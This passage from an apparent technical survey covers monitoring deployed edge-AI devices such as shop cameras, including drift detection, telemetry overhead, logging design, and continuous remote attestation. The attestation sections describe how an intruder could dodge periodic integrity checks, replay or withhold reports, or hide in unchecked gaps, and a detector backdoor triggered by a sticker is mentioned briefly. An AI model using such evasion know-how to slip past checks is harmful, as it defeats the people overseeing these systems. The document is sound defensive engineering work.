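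The faults Qiu and colleagues found were mundane, but they often reduced accuracy substantially. Some networks expect colour values from −1 to 1. If a developer supplies values from 0 to 1, the network receives a washed-out picture and gives no error message. This mistake reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by up to about 20%. Swapping the red and blue channels reduced it by 7% to 19%, and turning the picture by 90 degrees reduced it by 21% to 39%. Two object detectors, which are closer to the shop cameras' model, lost at most 4% from wrong colours or scaling. Qiu and colleagues also found compressed 8-bit versions of MobileNet that got every image wrong. Using the layer comparison, they traced this to two faulty operations in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones, and reported the faults to its developers.

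Comparing telemetry across devices can distinguish a fault in one camera from a change that affects a whole region or every camera with the same firmware. *Nazar*, which Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023) built for models on phones, makes this kind of comparison. The phone flags an input as drifted if the model's highest confidence is below 0.9, and sends the flag to a central log with the time, place, device and weather. It also sends about 1% of the inputs themselves, which the system later uses to adapt the model.

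A single flag is weak evidence of drift. On a test set in which half the images had drifted, the best threshold reached an F1 score of 0.73, while flagging every image would have scored 0.67. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of drifted images that the detector catches, and 1 is perfect. Hao and colleagues also tried the KS test, which did slightly better on batches of more than four images, but they rejected it because a phone may take days to collect a batch.

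Nazar pools these flags across devices to find their likely causes. In Hao and colleagues' example, the log has five entries from two phones, one in New York and one in Helsinki. Both entries from snowy weather are flagged, but only one of the three from clear weather is, so a flag is three times as likely in snow. New York is also a possible cause, with flags on two of its three entries against one of two in Helsinki. Nazar takes the strongest cause first and clears the flags on the snowy entries. New York then has one flag in three entries, which is below the system's threshold, so snow is the only cause left.

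The system then adapts a separate version of the model to each cause. On street photographs from European cities, this gave an average accuracy 10% to 19% higher than adapting one model to everything. However, Hao and colleagues added the snow, rain and fog to the photographs artificially, based on old weather records. The log included the weather, so the right explanation was always available. They acknowledge that if a batch of bad lenses caused the problem and the log did not record the lens maker, the system might attribute it to the location or the phone model instead. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a later version of *Nazar* at the ASPLOS conference. Testing on artificial conditions is common in this field. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and auditing and found many prototypes but fewer tests in realistic production.

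The shop company could use the same calculation without any automatic adaptation. Suppose 60 of the 500 cameras with new firmware (12%) show unusual confidence, compared with 190 of the other 9,500 (2%). That would be a strong reason to stop the update. The company can't make this comparison if every camera gets the firmware on the same night, so it should update a few hundred first.

**Disagreement between models.** Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, tries to detect only harmful drift. It trains the last layer of a classifier to hold a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. The device draws many sets of weights from this range, runs each on a batch of new inputs, and counts how often each set's predictions differ from the main model's. If the highest rate of disagreement is unusually high compared with the rate on familiar data, the device raises an alarm. This takes little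 extra computation because all the sets share the rest of the network.

On tissue images from a different hospital, D3M detected the loss of accuracy in 89% of trials with 10 images and 99% with 50. It was much less reliable on heart disease records, where it detected the loss in 69% of trials with 50 patients, and that figure varied by 33 percentage points between runs. Its false alarm rate was just under 10%. At that rate, the shop company would get up to 1,000 false alarms a day if it adapted the method to its detector and checked every camera daily. Acting only after a camera raised alarms three days in a row would cut this to about 10 a day, if the days were independent, but would delay the response to real faults.

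*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) addresses the same trade-off in wireless networks, with a system that triggers retraining only when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of an unnecessary update. The paper reports F1 scores of up to 0.94 for locating devices and 1.00 for finding faulty links. The system's detectors need no new labels, but they learn from the original ones, so it is unclear how well they would handle a kind of change that those labels don't cover.

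### What it costs to correct drift on the device

Retraining a model on the device can take more computation than running it. Ramanujam and colleagues tested two earlier systems on a Jetson Nano, an older and much slower module than the shop cameras' Orin Nano. Ekya, which keeps retraining a single model on recent video, used 84% of the GPU's time for retraining. RECL, which keeps a library of models for different scenes, used 71% to maintain the library. This left little time for analysing video, and median accuracy was 60% lower for Ekya and 54% lower for RECL than on a server GPU.

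Their own system, Legilimens, keeps two copies of the model in memory, one holding what different scenes have in common and the other specialised for the current scene. Every 30 seconds the device pauses its analysis and retrains the specialised copy, starting from the common one, on a small set of varied images labelled by a larger model. It stops early if further training adds little. Retraining took between a tenth and about a third of the computation the earlier systems needed, and median accuracy was 18% to 45% higher. Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues (2026) published the same system as *Remembrall* at the NSDI conference in May, with the same results.

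These tests measure accuracy as agreement with a larger model, so they would miss any mistake that both models make. The videos came from drones and dashcams, whose surroundings change every few minutes. The view from a fixed camera in a shop changes over weeks, so the company could retrain its detector in the office and send out an update. Microcontrollers have far less computing power to spare, and little research covers drift on them. Of the 146 works that Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) selected for *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*, 12 deal with concept drift.

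Retraining on the device also conflicts with attestation. A model that changes every 30 seconds soon stops matching its approved hash, so the verifier would reject a camera that is working correctly. The company could attest the retraining program and the starting model instead, but then it would have to trust the pictures the camera learns from, which anyone who walks into the shop can influence. If the company retrains the model in its office, every camera runs a model whose hash the verifier already has.

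## How much does monitoring cost the device, and how is the cost kept down?

Every reading in the previous section takes time, energy, memory or bandwidth. Overhead is the extra amount a device uses because of monitoring, as a share of what the same device uses without it:

overhead = (monitored − baseline) / baseline

The formula applies to both latency and energy, and the results can differ. A logging program on an idle processor core may not slow the model, but it still draws power, which matters for a battery-powered wildlife recorder.

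Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, measured how monitoring affected latency and energy use on a board with a reprogrammable chip that ran image models. Extra circuits and software monitored the board's sensors, processor, memory and temperature and diagnosed the cause of any fault. In normal operation, they raised median latency from 12.8 to 13.2 milliseconds (3.1%) and energy per inference from 64.0 to 66.6 millijoules (4.1%). Much of the monitoring ran on separate processor cores, whose use rose from 3.2% to 21.7%, so a device without spare cores would probably slow down more.

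Many researchers report lost throughput, such as fewer frames per second, instead of added time per frame. The two percentages are nearly equal when the loss is small but far apart when it is large. Marasini and Zhou (2026), in *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, ran YOLOv8n, a small object detector, on a Raspberry Pi 5 while recording temperature, clock speed, and processor and memory use twice a second. The frame rate fell from 14.58 to 14.30 per second, a loss of 1.9%, and each frame took 1.33 milliseconds longer, also 1.9%. If the frame rate had halved, each frame would have taken 100% longer.

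### Why averages hide the slowest frames

Average overhead can hide slow frames. Suppose a shop camera running at 30 frames per second writes its log to storage once a second, and the frame that coincides with the write takes 37 milliseconds instead of 22. The average overhead is only 2.3%, but one frame every second is late, so an operator should also calculate overhead for the 99th percentile.

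*Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (Swami and Chougule, 2026) measured this effect on a Jetson Orin Nano, the module in the shop cameras. A small image classifier ran while another program wrote continuously to storage. Average latency rose by 21%, from 1.23 to 1.49 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile rose by about 80%, from 1.28 to 2.32 milliseconds. This was a stress test, with much heavier writing than a sensible logger would cause. It had only three runs of 100 inferences, so each run's 99th percentile depends on its one or two slowest inferences.

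Heavy load can also disrupt measurement. Swami and Chougule switched an output pin on before each inference and off afterwards, and recorded the pin with an outside instrument. The software logged 100 completed inferences in each of three runs, so the instrument should have recorded 200 switches each time. It recorded 2, 122 and none. They could not tell whether the fault lay in the board or in the recording equipment. An operator with 10,000 cameras cannot attach an instrument to every one, but can use one on a camera in the office to check the software's timings.

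Even this check has a small overhead. *Per-Platform GPIO Overhead in Hardware-Validated Edge ML Inference Timing* (Swami and Chougule, 2026) reports that switching the pin added about 20 microseconds per inference on an Orin Nano and 86 on a Raspberry Pi 4. That is 2% and 7% of the 1.2-millisecond inference they tested, but well under 1% of the shop detector's 22 milliseconds.

### Why short tests mislead

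Throttling can take half an hour to have its full effect. Marasini and Zhou measured the 1.9% overhead in five-minute runs, when the Raspberry Pi processed about 14.6 frames a second, which is also its speed with a fan. Without a fan, the chip reached 84.8°C during half an hour of continuous work, throttled 1,823 times and averaged 12.3 frames a second. The short test is therefore a poor guide to telemetry's overhead on a hot board, where a little extra work can cause more throttling.

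Short tests can also make a good setting look bad. When Marasini and Zhou cut the maximum clock speed by 25%, the board lost about 15% of its frame rate in five-minute runs. Over 30 minutes it lost only 1.4%, because the chip kept throttling at the original speed but never overheated at the lower one.

Phones take about as long to reach a steady speed. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that a phone training a language model took 32 to 38 minutes to come within 5% of its final, throttled speed. *ThermE* (2026) reports that an edge chip running a language model made its first lasting cut in GPU speed after 22 minutes. After 45 minutes, the time to first token was 2.43 times its reference level.

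The order of the tests also affects the measured overhead, because phones can slow down as they heat up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro slowed from 40.5 to 23.7 tokens a second under sustained load, while a Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by only 15%. If an engineer measured the baseline on a cold iPhone and then tested a monitoring program on the same phone once it was hot, even a program with no overhead would appear to make each token take 71% longer. The engineer can avoid this by running both tests until the speed settles, alternating monitored and unmonitored runs, and keeping the room temperature and power mode the same.

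Pauses between runs may not be enough to keep one run from affecting the next. *Edge GPU Aware Multiple AI Model Pipeline for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2025) found that the order in which models ran changed their reported power use even with long idle gaps, so the researchers restarted the machine before testing each model. A phone's thermal signal is also a poor guide to when its speed has recovered. In the smartphone training study, speed recovered within about six minutes after the work stopped, but the iPhone's thermal signal took 26 minutes to return to normal.

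### Measuring energy

Energy overhead is harder to measure than latency because the built-in sensors are slow and incomplete. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* reports that a Jetson's sensors measure the module but not the board it sits on or anything attached to that board. They could therefore miss a mobile modem, which may use more energy sending telemetry than the processor uses collecting it. The study also found that readings meant to be one second apart could be off by 200 milliseconds, so the researchers calculated energy by multiplying each power reading by the actual time since the last one and adding up the results.

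*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that the power reading on NVIDIA's larger GPUs is an average over one second. One reading would average 30 camera frames and the gaps between them. Those GPUs also have a counter of total energy used, and the change in its value over a run is a more reliable figure. For a device without such a counter, an external meter is the safest choice. Marasini and Zhou put one on the power cable and took 1,000 readings a second.

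### Counters and profilers

GPU counters are readings, such as temperature, power and clock speed, that the hardware already keeps, so reading one only means fetching a number. By contrast, a kernel profiler examines each kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, in enough detail to show why it is slow. This can mean interrupting the work or running it several times.

Overhead varies widely between monitoring methods. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine NVIDIA counters once a second to find out whether a GPU was training a model. They state that reading the counters does not measurably slow the GPU. They give an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for WAVE, another group's system that uses NVIDIA's kernel profiler. At that rate, a 22-millisecond frame would take between 0.29 and 1.19 seconds, which is too slow for a camera in service,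 so the profiler is only practical in the office.

Rahman and Tajdari tested nine GPU models, none of them an edge module, but other papers give figures for small boards. Node Exporter is a common open-source agent, a background program that reports a machine's processor, memory and network use. *OrbitChain* (2025) ran it every second on Jetson Orin Nanos and Raspberry Pis, where it used 0.3% CPU and 14 MB of memory. *Zero Touch Predictive Orchestration* (2026) tested a different agent on a Raspberry Pi 4 for a week, and its memory use stayed steady whether it took readings every 20 seconds or every second.

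Reading counters less often reduces the overhead further and barely changes averages. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), readings every 30 seconds over 50 minutes gave an average efficiency within 0.22 percentage points of that from readings every second. The measurements were from a data-centre GPU under steady or regularly alternating load. Readings 30 seconds apart could easily miss a two-second jump in a camera's temperature or a brief drop in clock speed.

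### Timing a language model on a phone

A profiler that collects only times can be much lighter. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is one for language models on phones. It reads the clock before and after each phase, such as reading the prompt (prefill) and generating tokens (decode). For individual kernels, it collects timestamps from the phone's graphics software for when the kernel joined the queue, went to the GPU, started and finished. These give the time each kernel spent waiting and running, and the kernel's code doesn't have to change.

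Wang and colleagues compared these timings with those of Google's Android GPU Inspector, which needs a computer connected to the phone. For five models on a Pixel 8 Pro, the total times agreed to within about 0.01%. Timings were less accurate for the step that picks each token, because it usually takes less than a tenth of a millisecond and an error of a few microseconds is a large share of that. There was no trusted tool for timing single kernels, so they added 50 or 1,000 copies of a kernel to the model, measured how much longer the phase took, and divided the extra time by the number of copies. LM-Meter's times differed from these estimates by less than 4% on average and by 10% at worst.

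With the phone in its power-saving mode, LM-Meter reduced prefill speed by 2.58% and decode speed by 0.99%. An earlier profiler, MELTing Point, reduced prefill speed by 22% and decode speed by more than 93%. At a 93% loss, each token takes about 14 times as long to generate, so the phone's behaviour under that profiler is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues did not measure energy use, which may matter more to a phone user than a 1% loss of speed.

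### OpenTelemetry on small boards

OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with free software, for collecting metrics (numbers measured over time), logs (lists of events) and traces (the steps of one request and how long each took). Its Collector, a separate program that receives this data and passes it on, was designed for servers. Zhang's *A Budget-Based Frugal Observability Governor for Decentralized Edge Agents* cites a sizing guide that gives the Collector 512 MB of memory and a full processor core. On the shop camera's Orin Nano, that would be about 6% of the memory and one of six cores.

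A device can use OpenTelemetry's libraries while the Collector runs on a bigger machine. Costa, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of arrangement in *Achieving Observability on Fog Computing with the use of open-source tools*, using Raspberry Pi 4 boards that replayed data from rubbish trucks in Melbourne. Each board ran Node Exporter for metrics, Filebeat for logs and an OpenTelemetry library for traces. Together these used under 12% of the processor on average and less than 150 MB of memory. The storage and search programs ran on larger machines nearby, and one of those programs alone used almost 4.5 GB of memory.

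The metrics produced far more data than the logs or traces. With its default settings, Node Exporter supplied 65 KB every five seconds, or about 46 MB an hour, compared with 3.5 MB for logs and 1 MB for traces. At least a fifth of the metrics data was help text explaining what each metric meant, and dozens of the metrics described the agent's programming language. Costa and colleagues removed the help text, kept only the metrics they needed and collected them every ten seconds. This reduced the total for four trucks, including logs and traces, from 10 GB a week to 2 GB. The trucks also sent 291 GB of video a week, so telemetry added less than 1%. For a device that sends no video, the same telemetry could be most of its traffic.

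### Ways to reduce the overhead

The simplest way to reduce monitoring overhead is to count events instead of logging them. A log line might take 100 bytes for every dropped frame, while a counter takes eight bytes however many frames the camera drops. A running total also remains useful when a report is lost. If one report gives 1,204 dropped frames, the next never arrives and the one after gives 1,260, the operator still knows the camera dropped 56 frames in between. The counter does not show when each frame was dropped or what else was happening.

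Recording should also avoid delaying the model. The program running the model can write each record to a fixed-size block of memory and carry on, while a lower-priority program reads the records and stores or sends them. When the block is full, new records overwrite the oldest ones, so the model never has to wait and the logger can't use up the device's memory. Marasini and Zhou used a queue for this reason, and 1.9% is the overhead that remained. The program should count the records it overwrites so that the operator doesn't mistake a gap in the data for a quiet period.

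Instead of storing every latency value, the device can keep a histogram, which counts how many frames fall into each latency range. The counts take the same space for a thousand frames as for a million. If each range is 10% wider than the one before, 73 ranges cover 1 millisecond to 1 second. At two bytes per count, the histogram takes 146 bytes, and any percentile calculated from it is within about 5% of the true value. This histogram is a type of sketch, a small summary with a known limit on its error. Other sketches estimate how many different values occurred or which were the most common.

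Histograms from different devices can be added together, but averaging the devices' percentiles doesn't give the combined percentile. Suppose one camera has a 99th percentile of 60 milliseconds because 5% of its frames are slow, and another has a 99th percentile of 22 milliseconds because none of its frames are slow. Across both cameras, 2.5% of frames are slow, so the combined 99th percentile is 60 milliseconds, while the average of the two percentiles is 41.

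When an operator does need full records, the device can keep a sample. Head sampling decides at the start of a trace, for example by keeping one frame in 100 at random. It takes almost no work, because the device records nothing for the other 99, but it cannot consider how a frame turned out. Tail sampling decides at the end, so it can keep every trace that was slow or failed, but it must hold each trace in memory until then. This is a burden on a server following thousands of requests across many machines, but trivial for a shop camera that finishes a frame in 22 milliseconds and records 200 bytes for it.

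Tail sampling biases the statistics unless the operator corrects for it. If 5% of a camera's frames are slow and the camera keeps records of all of those but only 1% of the rest, 84% of the records will be of slow frames. Each record should therefore include its sampling rate, so that the operator can count a normal frame kept at 1% as 100 frames.

Compression helps because neighbouring records are similar. A full timestamp takes eight bytes, but the gap since the previous frame fits in two. General-purpose compression works better on a batch than on one short message, because a batch contains more repetition. This compression takes processor time, so the device should do it when the model is idle or on a core the model doesn't need.

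Sending in batches also saves data. Setting up a new encrypted connection can take several kilobytes, more than a 500-byte summary. If it took 4 KB, a camera that reconnected every minute would send 5.8 MB a day on connection setup, eight times as much as the summaries themselves. The camera could instead keep one connection open, or send 60 summaries once an hour and the bulk of its data after the shop closes. A battery-powered device also saves energy by waking its radio less often. The drawback is delay, since a camera that breaks down at noon may never send its morning's data. It makes sense to send alarms immediately and let routine data wait.

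Finally, a device can wait until something unusual happens before recording in detail. The block of memory described above already holds the minutes before the event. More detailed measurement, such as kernel timing, can then run for a fixed time. Without that limit, the extra work could further delay a camera that is already late with its frames.

### The frugal governor

Zhang's frugal observability governor combines several of these ideas in three rules. It checks each reading before the device logs it:

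1. If the reading is an anomaly, the governor always logs it.
2. If the reading has changed since the previous one, the governor logs it, up to five such readings a minute.
3. It discards everything else.

To detect changes, the monitor rounds the values, hashes them and compares the hash with the previous one. One version flags any reading above a fixed limit as an anomaly. Another calculates the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the last 20 readings, and flags any reading more than two standard deviations from the average.

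Zhang tested the governor on a laptop with simulated temperature readings, one a second for two minutes. Normal readings were around 22°C and anomalies around 28.5°C, with about 11 anomalies in each of five trials.

| Method | Size of log | Anomalies logged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry library | 44.3 KB | 93.7% |
| Log every reading | 29.8 KB | 91.9% |
| Governor with moving average | 4.4 KB | 75.2% |
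| Governor with fixed limit of 27°C | 3.5 KB | 91.9% |
| Random 10% of readings | 1.4 KB | 7.2% |

The governor with a fixed limit logged as many anomalies as full logging in about an eighth of the space. But the limit suited anomalies whose size Zhang already knew, and operators rarely know this in advance. Small differences in the last column mean little, because a log of every reading should contain every anomaly, and its score of 91.9% suggests that the experiment itself lost about one anomaly per trial.

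The moving average did worse because the anomalies shifted the average they were compared with. If four of the last 20 readings were anomalies, the average would be 23.3°C and the standard deviation about 2.8°C. Another reading of 28.5°C would then be only 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and the governor would not flag it. Similarly, if someone knocked a shop camera towards the ceiling and it stayed there, the governor might flag the first few odd readings, then stop as the average adjusted to the new view. Comparing each reading with a reference from the day of installation would avoid this.

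Zhang also tried a version in which a small language model on the device double-checked each suspected anomaly. This version logged only 61.9% of them, mainly because each check took 200 to 800 milliseconds and delayed the readings queued behind it.

The first rule doesn't limit how many records a camera logs, which would be risky for a fleet. If a faulty update made every reading on 10,000 cameras look anomalous, they would all start logging everything at once. The shop company could limit each camera to, say, 100 anomaly records an hour and only count the rest.

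### How much data the shop cameras would send

Suppose each camera sends a 200-byte record for every frame, with the time, the latency of each step, the temperature and the confidence scores. At 30 frames a second:

200 bytes × 30 × 86,400 seconds = 518 MB a day

The 10,000 cameras would send 5.2 TB a day. If each camera instead signs and sends one 500-byte summary a minute, with counters and histograms:

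500 bytes × 1,440 minutes = 0.72 MB a day

The fleet would then send 7.2 GB a day, 720 times less. Node Exporter's default settings would produce more data than either method, 1.1 GB a day per camera. The operator can still answer most routine questions from the summary, but it loses detail that they may later want.

| Question | Record for every frame | Summary every minute |
|---|---|---|
| How many frames were late today? | Yes | Yes, if one of the ranges ends at 33 ms |
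| What was the fleet's 99th percentile latency? | Yes, exactly | Yes, within about 5% |
| Were the late frames the crowded ones? | Yes | No, unless the camera counted the two together |
| When exactly did the camera freeze for two seconds? | Yes | Only the minute in which it happened |
| How many detections would a new confidence threshold remove? | Yes | Only if one of the ranges ends at that threshold |

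The summary is useful only for questions that someone thought of before designing it. The company can recover much of the lost detail by keeping recent records on the camera. An hour of records takes 21.6 MB of memory, about 0.3% of the module's 8 GB. After an anomaly, the camera could send the last ten minutes, or 3.6 MB. If a tenth of the cameras did this each day, the fleet would send another 3.6 GB a day, for a total of about 11 GB.

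### Does sampling miss the failures that matter most?

Critics of sampling argue that a small random sample will probably miss serious failures because they are rare. Zhang's test seems to support this, since the 10% sample caught only 7.2% of the anomalies, close to the 10% expected by chance.

Whether sampling misses a rare fault depends on how many devices have it. Suppose a software fault spoils one frame in 100,000, about 26 a day on each camera, and the company keeps 1% of frames. The chance of catching at least one bad frame from a given camera in a day is 1 − 0.99^26, or 23%. But if all 10,000 cameras have the fault, they spoil about 260,000 frames a day, and the sample will contain about 2,600 of them. The critics' objection holds for a fault that is both rare and confined to a few cameras, such as a loose cable in one shop.

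Counters and anomaly rules largely prevent sampling from missing failures that the device can recognise. A counter includes every dropped frame, and tail sampling keeps the record of every slow frame.

Neither helps with failures that look normal to the device, and these may be the most harmful. Even a complete log of every frame would not expose the backdoor triggered by a sticker. Random sampling has an advantage over the rules here, because people checking random pictures can find mistakes that no rule flagged.

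The sample still has to be large enough to show a pattern. If the detector missed half of the 1% of visitors who use wheelchairs, a random sample of 400 pictures would contain about two such misses, which would be easy to overlook among about 28 mistakes in total. The company would have to deliberately collect extra pictures of a group that small.

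## Can an operator trust what the device reports between checks?

Suppose a shop camera restarts at 3 a.m., measures its software and sends a quote that passes every check. At 10 a.m. an intruder exploits a flaw in the program that receives the company's messages and takes over the running system. The TPM's registers still hold the 3 a.m. values. If the verifier sends a fresh nonce at 11 a.m., the TPM signs the old values with the new nonce, and the quote passes again. The intruder can also make the camera report 22 milliseconds a frame and 900 visitors a day, whatever the true figures are.

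### Checking while the device runs

MITRE, an American non-profit that does security research for the government, proposes a remedy in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). Version 0.9.6, published in May 2026 as a draft for public comment, covers programs that run inside TEEs, whether in a cloud, on an edge device or in a factory. It divides the evidence into three layers.

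| Layer | What the device checks | When | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Genuine hardware, firmware version, debugging switched off | At startup | Pass or fail |
| Image | Operating system, programs and model files | At startup and when a packaged program starts | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | Kernel tables, new programs, outgoing connections | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

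The runtime layer could catch the 10 a.m. intruder. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a table of functions that other programs may call. A rootkit, malware that hides inside the kernel, can redirect an entry in this table to its own code, for example to hide certain files. At each check, the device hashes the table and compares the hash with the one from startup. It also compares new programs and network connections with a list of expected ones, which would reveal a camera that opened a command prompt or contacted an unknown address. The alert verdict lets an operator record unexpected activity for a while and correct the list before such activity counts as a failure. A failure in any layer makes the overall verdict a failure.

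Spina and colleagues leave the weights out of the runtime checks. They note that weights can exceed 100 GB, and rely instead on authenticated decryption when the model loads. An attacker who flips bits of the weights in memory after that would go undetected unless the operator adds one of the repeated weight checks described earlier.

The appraiser, which compares evidence with reference values, runs inside the TEE or just beside it and sends out only a signed verdict. Raw evidence, such as lists of running programs, stays on the device. This also saves a lot of traffic, since a kernel check may read gigabytes of memory, too much for a shop camera to send over a mobile link every minute.

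The drawback is that the operator can't repeat the comparison and has to trust the appraiser. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a misconfigured or altered appraiser could sign false passes "with full authority", and suggest adding a hash of its rules to the image evidence. They allow it to run as a packaged program next to the workload, where it would normally share a kernel with the software it checks, so an intruder who controlled that kernel could probably tamper with the appraiser. They also allow it to run at a higher privilege level, which is much safer because the workload's kernel can't reach it there.

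The shop cameras run their detector outside a TEE. The nearest equivalent would be a small appraiser in the protected part of the Arm processor. The appraiser could read the main system's memory, but the main system could not alter the appraiser.

### How often to check

If the appraiser checks every T minutes, and a compromise starts at a random moment and lasts d minutes, with d shorter than T, the chance that a check falls within it is

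d / T

An intruder who needs two minutes to copy a key from memory has a 3% chance (2/60) of being present during an hourly check. One who returns for two minutes every day for a month has a 64% chance of being present during at least one (1 − (58/60)^30). These figures apply only to compromises the check can detect, because checks at any interval will miss one that changes nothing the appraiser examines.

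The formula also assumes that the intruder doesn't know the timetable. Someone who knows that checks happen on the hour can arrive at one minute past, restore everything at 59 minutes past, and avoid every check. The appraiser can prevent this by checking at random moments that average one an hour. The two-minute visit still has a 3% chance of detection, and the 58-minute visit now has a 62% chance (1 − e^(−58/60)). But a lasting compromise may now go unchecked for more than an hour, because some gaps between checks will be longer than average.

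Spina and colleagues also recommend that operators be able to request a check at any time, for instance after news of an attack. This is useful, but on a camera the request arrives through the ordinary operating system, where an intruder may see it and have time to clean up before the check runs. A secret timer in the protected part of the chip can start checks without warning the intruder.

Frequent checks take processor time and bandwidth. The draft requires a signature that resists quantum computers, such as ML-DSA, and the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes. The table shows the effect on one camera and includes the silence rule, which the next part explains.

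| Interval | Chance of catching a two-minute compromise | Silence before the device counts as failed | Signatures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 2 minutes | 3.5 MB |
| 10 minutes | 20% | 20 minutes | 0.35 MB |
| 1 hour | 3% | 2 hours | 58 KB |
| 1 day | 0.1% | 2 days | 2.4 KB |

At one-minute intervals, the signatures alone would total almost five times the camera's 0.72 MB of daily telemetry. If the camera sent its verdict and telemetry summary in one message, a single signature could cover both.

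### When a device goes quiet

An intruder who can't forge a passing report can still stop the camera from reporting a failure. Spina and colleagues therefore treat a missing report as a failure, and recommend waiting twice the checking interval before doing so, to allow for one lost message. With hourly checks, a camera that an intruder takes over just after a passing report can remain trusted for almost two hours.

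A short interval reduces that time but produces false alarms on a poor network. If each of the 10,000 cameras lost its connection for more than two minutes once a week, one-minute checks would mark about 1,400 healthy cameras as failed every day. The draft's advice after a failure is to replace the whole installation rather than repair it. That is reasonable for a virtual machine in a cloud but excessive for a camera whose shop had a power cut. The company would do better to treat silence and bad evidence differently. A silent camera could lose access until it passes a new check, and only a camera with bad evidence would need its software reinstalled.

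The silence rule has little effect if the camera's credentials stay valid for a month. Spina and colleagues recommend that credentials last no more than two or three checking intervals, or up to three hours with hourly checks, so that they expire soon after a device stops passing its checks. Until they expire, another service that accepts them without asking the verifier might still trust a compromised camera after the verifier has stopped trusting it.

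**Devices that are offline for days.** A camera on a fishing boat may be out of range for six days, so a two-hour rule would fail it on every trip. The company could lease it a model key for seven days and have the onboard appraiser check the device every hour and block the key after a bad result. An intruder who defeated the appraiser would have up to seven days with the key. The lease also needs a clock that the intruder can't turn back. A TPM's clock only moves forward, and the TPM can block a key after a set time, although the clock stops while the power is off.

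Back in port, the operator would collect the camera's 144 signed verdicts and check that none was missing. Spina and colleagues require a complete new attestation after every restart before anyone trusts the device again, but no verifier is available at sea. If the camera restarted there, the operator would have to treat everything after the restart as unconfirmed until the camera had passed a check in port.

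A factory controller may read its sensors and adjust a motor every 10 milliseconds, and a check that delays this could damage the machine. Spina and colleagues say that checks must stay outside the time reserved for control, or slow down to make room. If control takes 7 of every 10 milliseconds, 3 are left for checks. Hashing a 40 MB model at 1 GB per second takes 40 milliseconds, so the controller would have to spread it over 14 cycles. Malware could use the pauses to move from memory that is about to be checked into memory that has already been checked, so the order in which the controller checks memory should be secret.

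The draft recommends withdrawing the keys that a failed device needs, which stops it from working. On a controller that keeps a furnace within safe limits, this could be worse than the intrusion. The operator should therefore decide beforehand which functions continue without keys and who has to approve a shutdown.

### Tying telemetry to attested software

A good verdict on the camera does not show that a particular visitor count came from it. Spina and colleagues describe a way to sign verdicts that would work equally well for telemetry:

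1. When the reporting program starts, it generates a signing key and has the device attest it, as Duddu and colleagues suggest for inference results.
2. The program signs every report, including the device's identity, the time and a counter that goes up by one with each report.
3. The operator rejects any report whose counter is not higher than the last one received.

If an intruder resends Monday's healthy report, number 4,310, on Friday, the operator rejects it because number 10,070 has already arrived. A jump from 10,070 to 10,073 would show that two reports are missing. A restart resets the counter but also replaces the signing key, so an old report with a high number fails the signature check.

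This scheme has a serious weakness if the evidence covers only startup. An intruder who breaks in later can get the reporting program to sign false numbers without stealing the key. The signature shows which software started and, with runtime checks, that the software still looked right at the last check.

A hash chain protects the reports that the device stored before the break-in. Like a TPM register, it combines each new report with the hash of everything before it, so changing one report changes every later hash. But an intruder with the signing key can recalculate the whole chain, so the device has to send its latest hash somewhere the intruder can't alter it. If it does so every hour, the intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of reports from before the break-in without contradicting a hash that the operator already has.

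Sokolov argues that a signed log proves little by itself, because the software in doubt fills in every field. In Sokolov's design, the TPM's quote includes a hash of the log entry together with the verifier's nonce, which links the entry to one measured state of the machine. When Sokolov presented a forged entry with a genuine quote, the check failed, although this test, like the nonce tests, used an emulated TPM.

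The service that passes verdicts on to the operator, which the draft calls the publisher, could also be dishonest. It can't forge a verdict without the device's key, but it could withhold a failure or keep repeating an old pass. The counter exposes repeated verdicts, and the silence rule limits withholding. Spina and colleagues also propose recording verdicts in a public log that nobody can edit, such as Sigstore's Rekor, so that anyone can compare it with what the publisher sent. They say that a discrepancy proves the publisher lied, but that holds only if the appraiser's entries reach the log by a route the publisher doesn't control. Otherwise, the publisher can leave the same failure out of both the log and its reports to the operator.

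### What a valid report leaves unproved

Someone could put a screen playing a video of an empty shop in front of the camera. The sensor, software, model and signature would all be genuine, but the device would report zero visitors. The company could notice by comparing the count with till receipts or a second camera, but not by running attestation checks more often.

An intruder can also change what a program does without changing any file or kernel table. If the intruder raised the detector's confidence threshold in memory, for example, the camera would run the same programs and make the same connections as before. Spina and colleagues list attacks that alter only data among the risks their framework does not cover. The runtime checks have other gaps as well:

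- Hashing the kernel's tables does not reveal an intruder who uses the kernel's own debugging features to intercept its functions. The draft asks implementers either to list these interceptions or to disclose that they don't.
- Scripts in languages such as Python, common in AI software, may load new code that no startup measurement covered.
- Malware that hides stolen data inside traffic to an approved address looks like normal behaviour.

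The draft also leaves physical attacks to the cloud provider's security staff. A shop camera has no such staff, so an operator who applies the framework at the edge has to handle these attacks separately.

An adversarial input is a real picture that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Software on the device can look for such pictures, but a distant owner has to trust its report. *VERA* (Chatterjee, Talapatra and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to verify the result. Its detector uses hardware performance counters, which processors keep for events such as failed memory look-ups. An adversarial picture activates different parts of the network, so the counts can fall outside the range that ordinary pictures produce.

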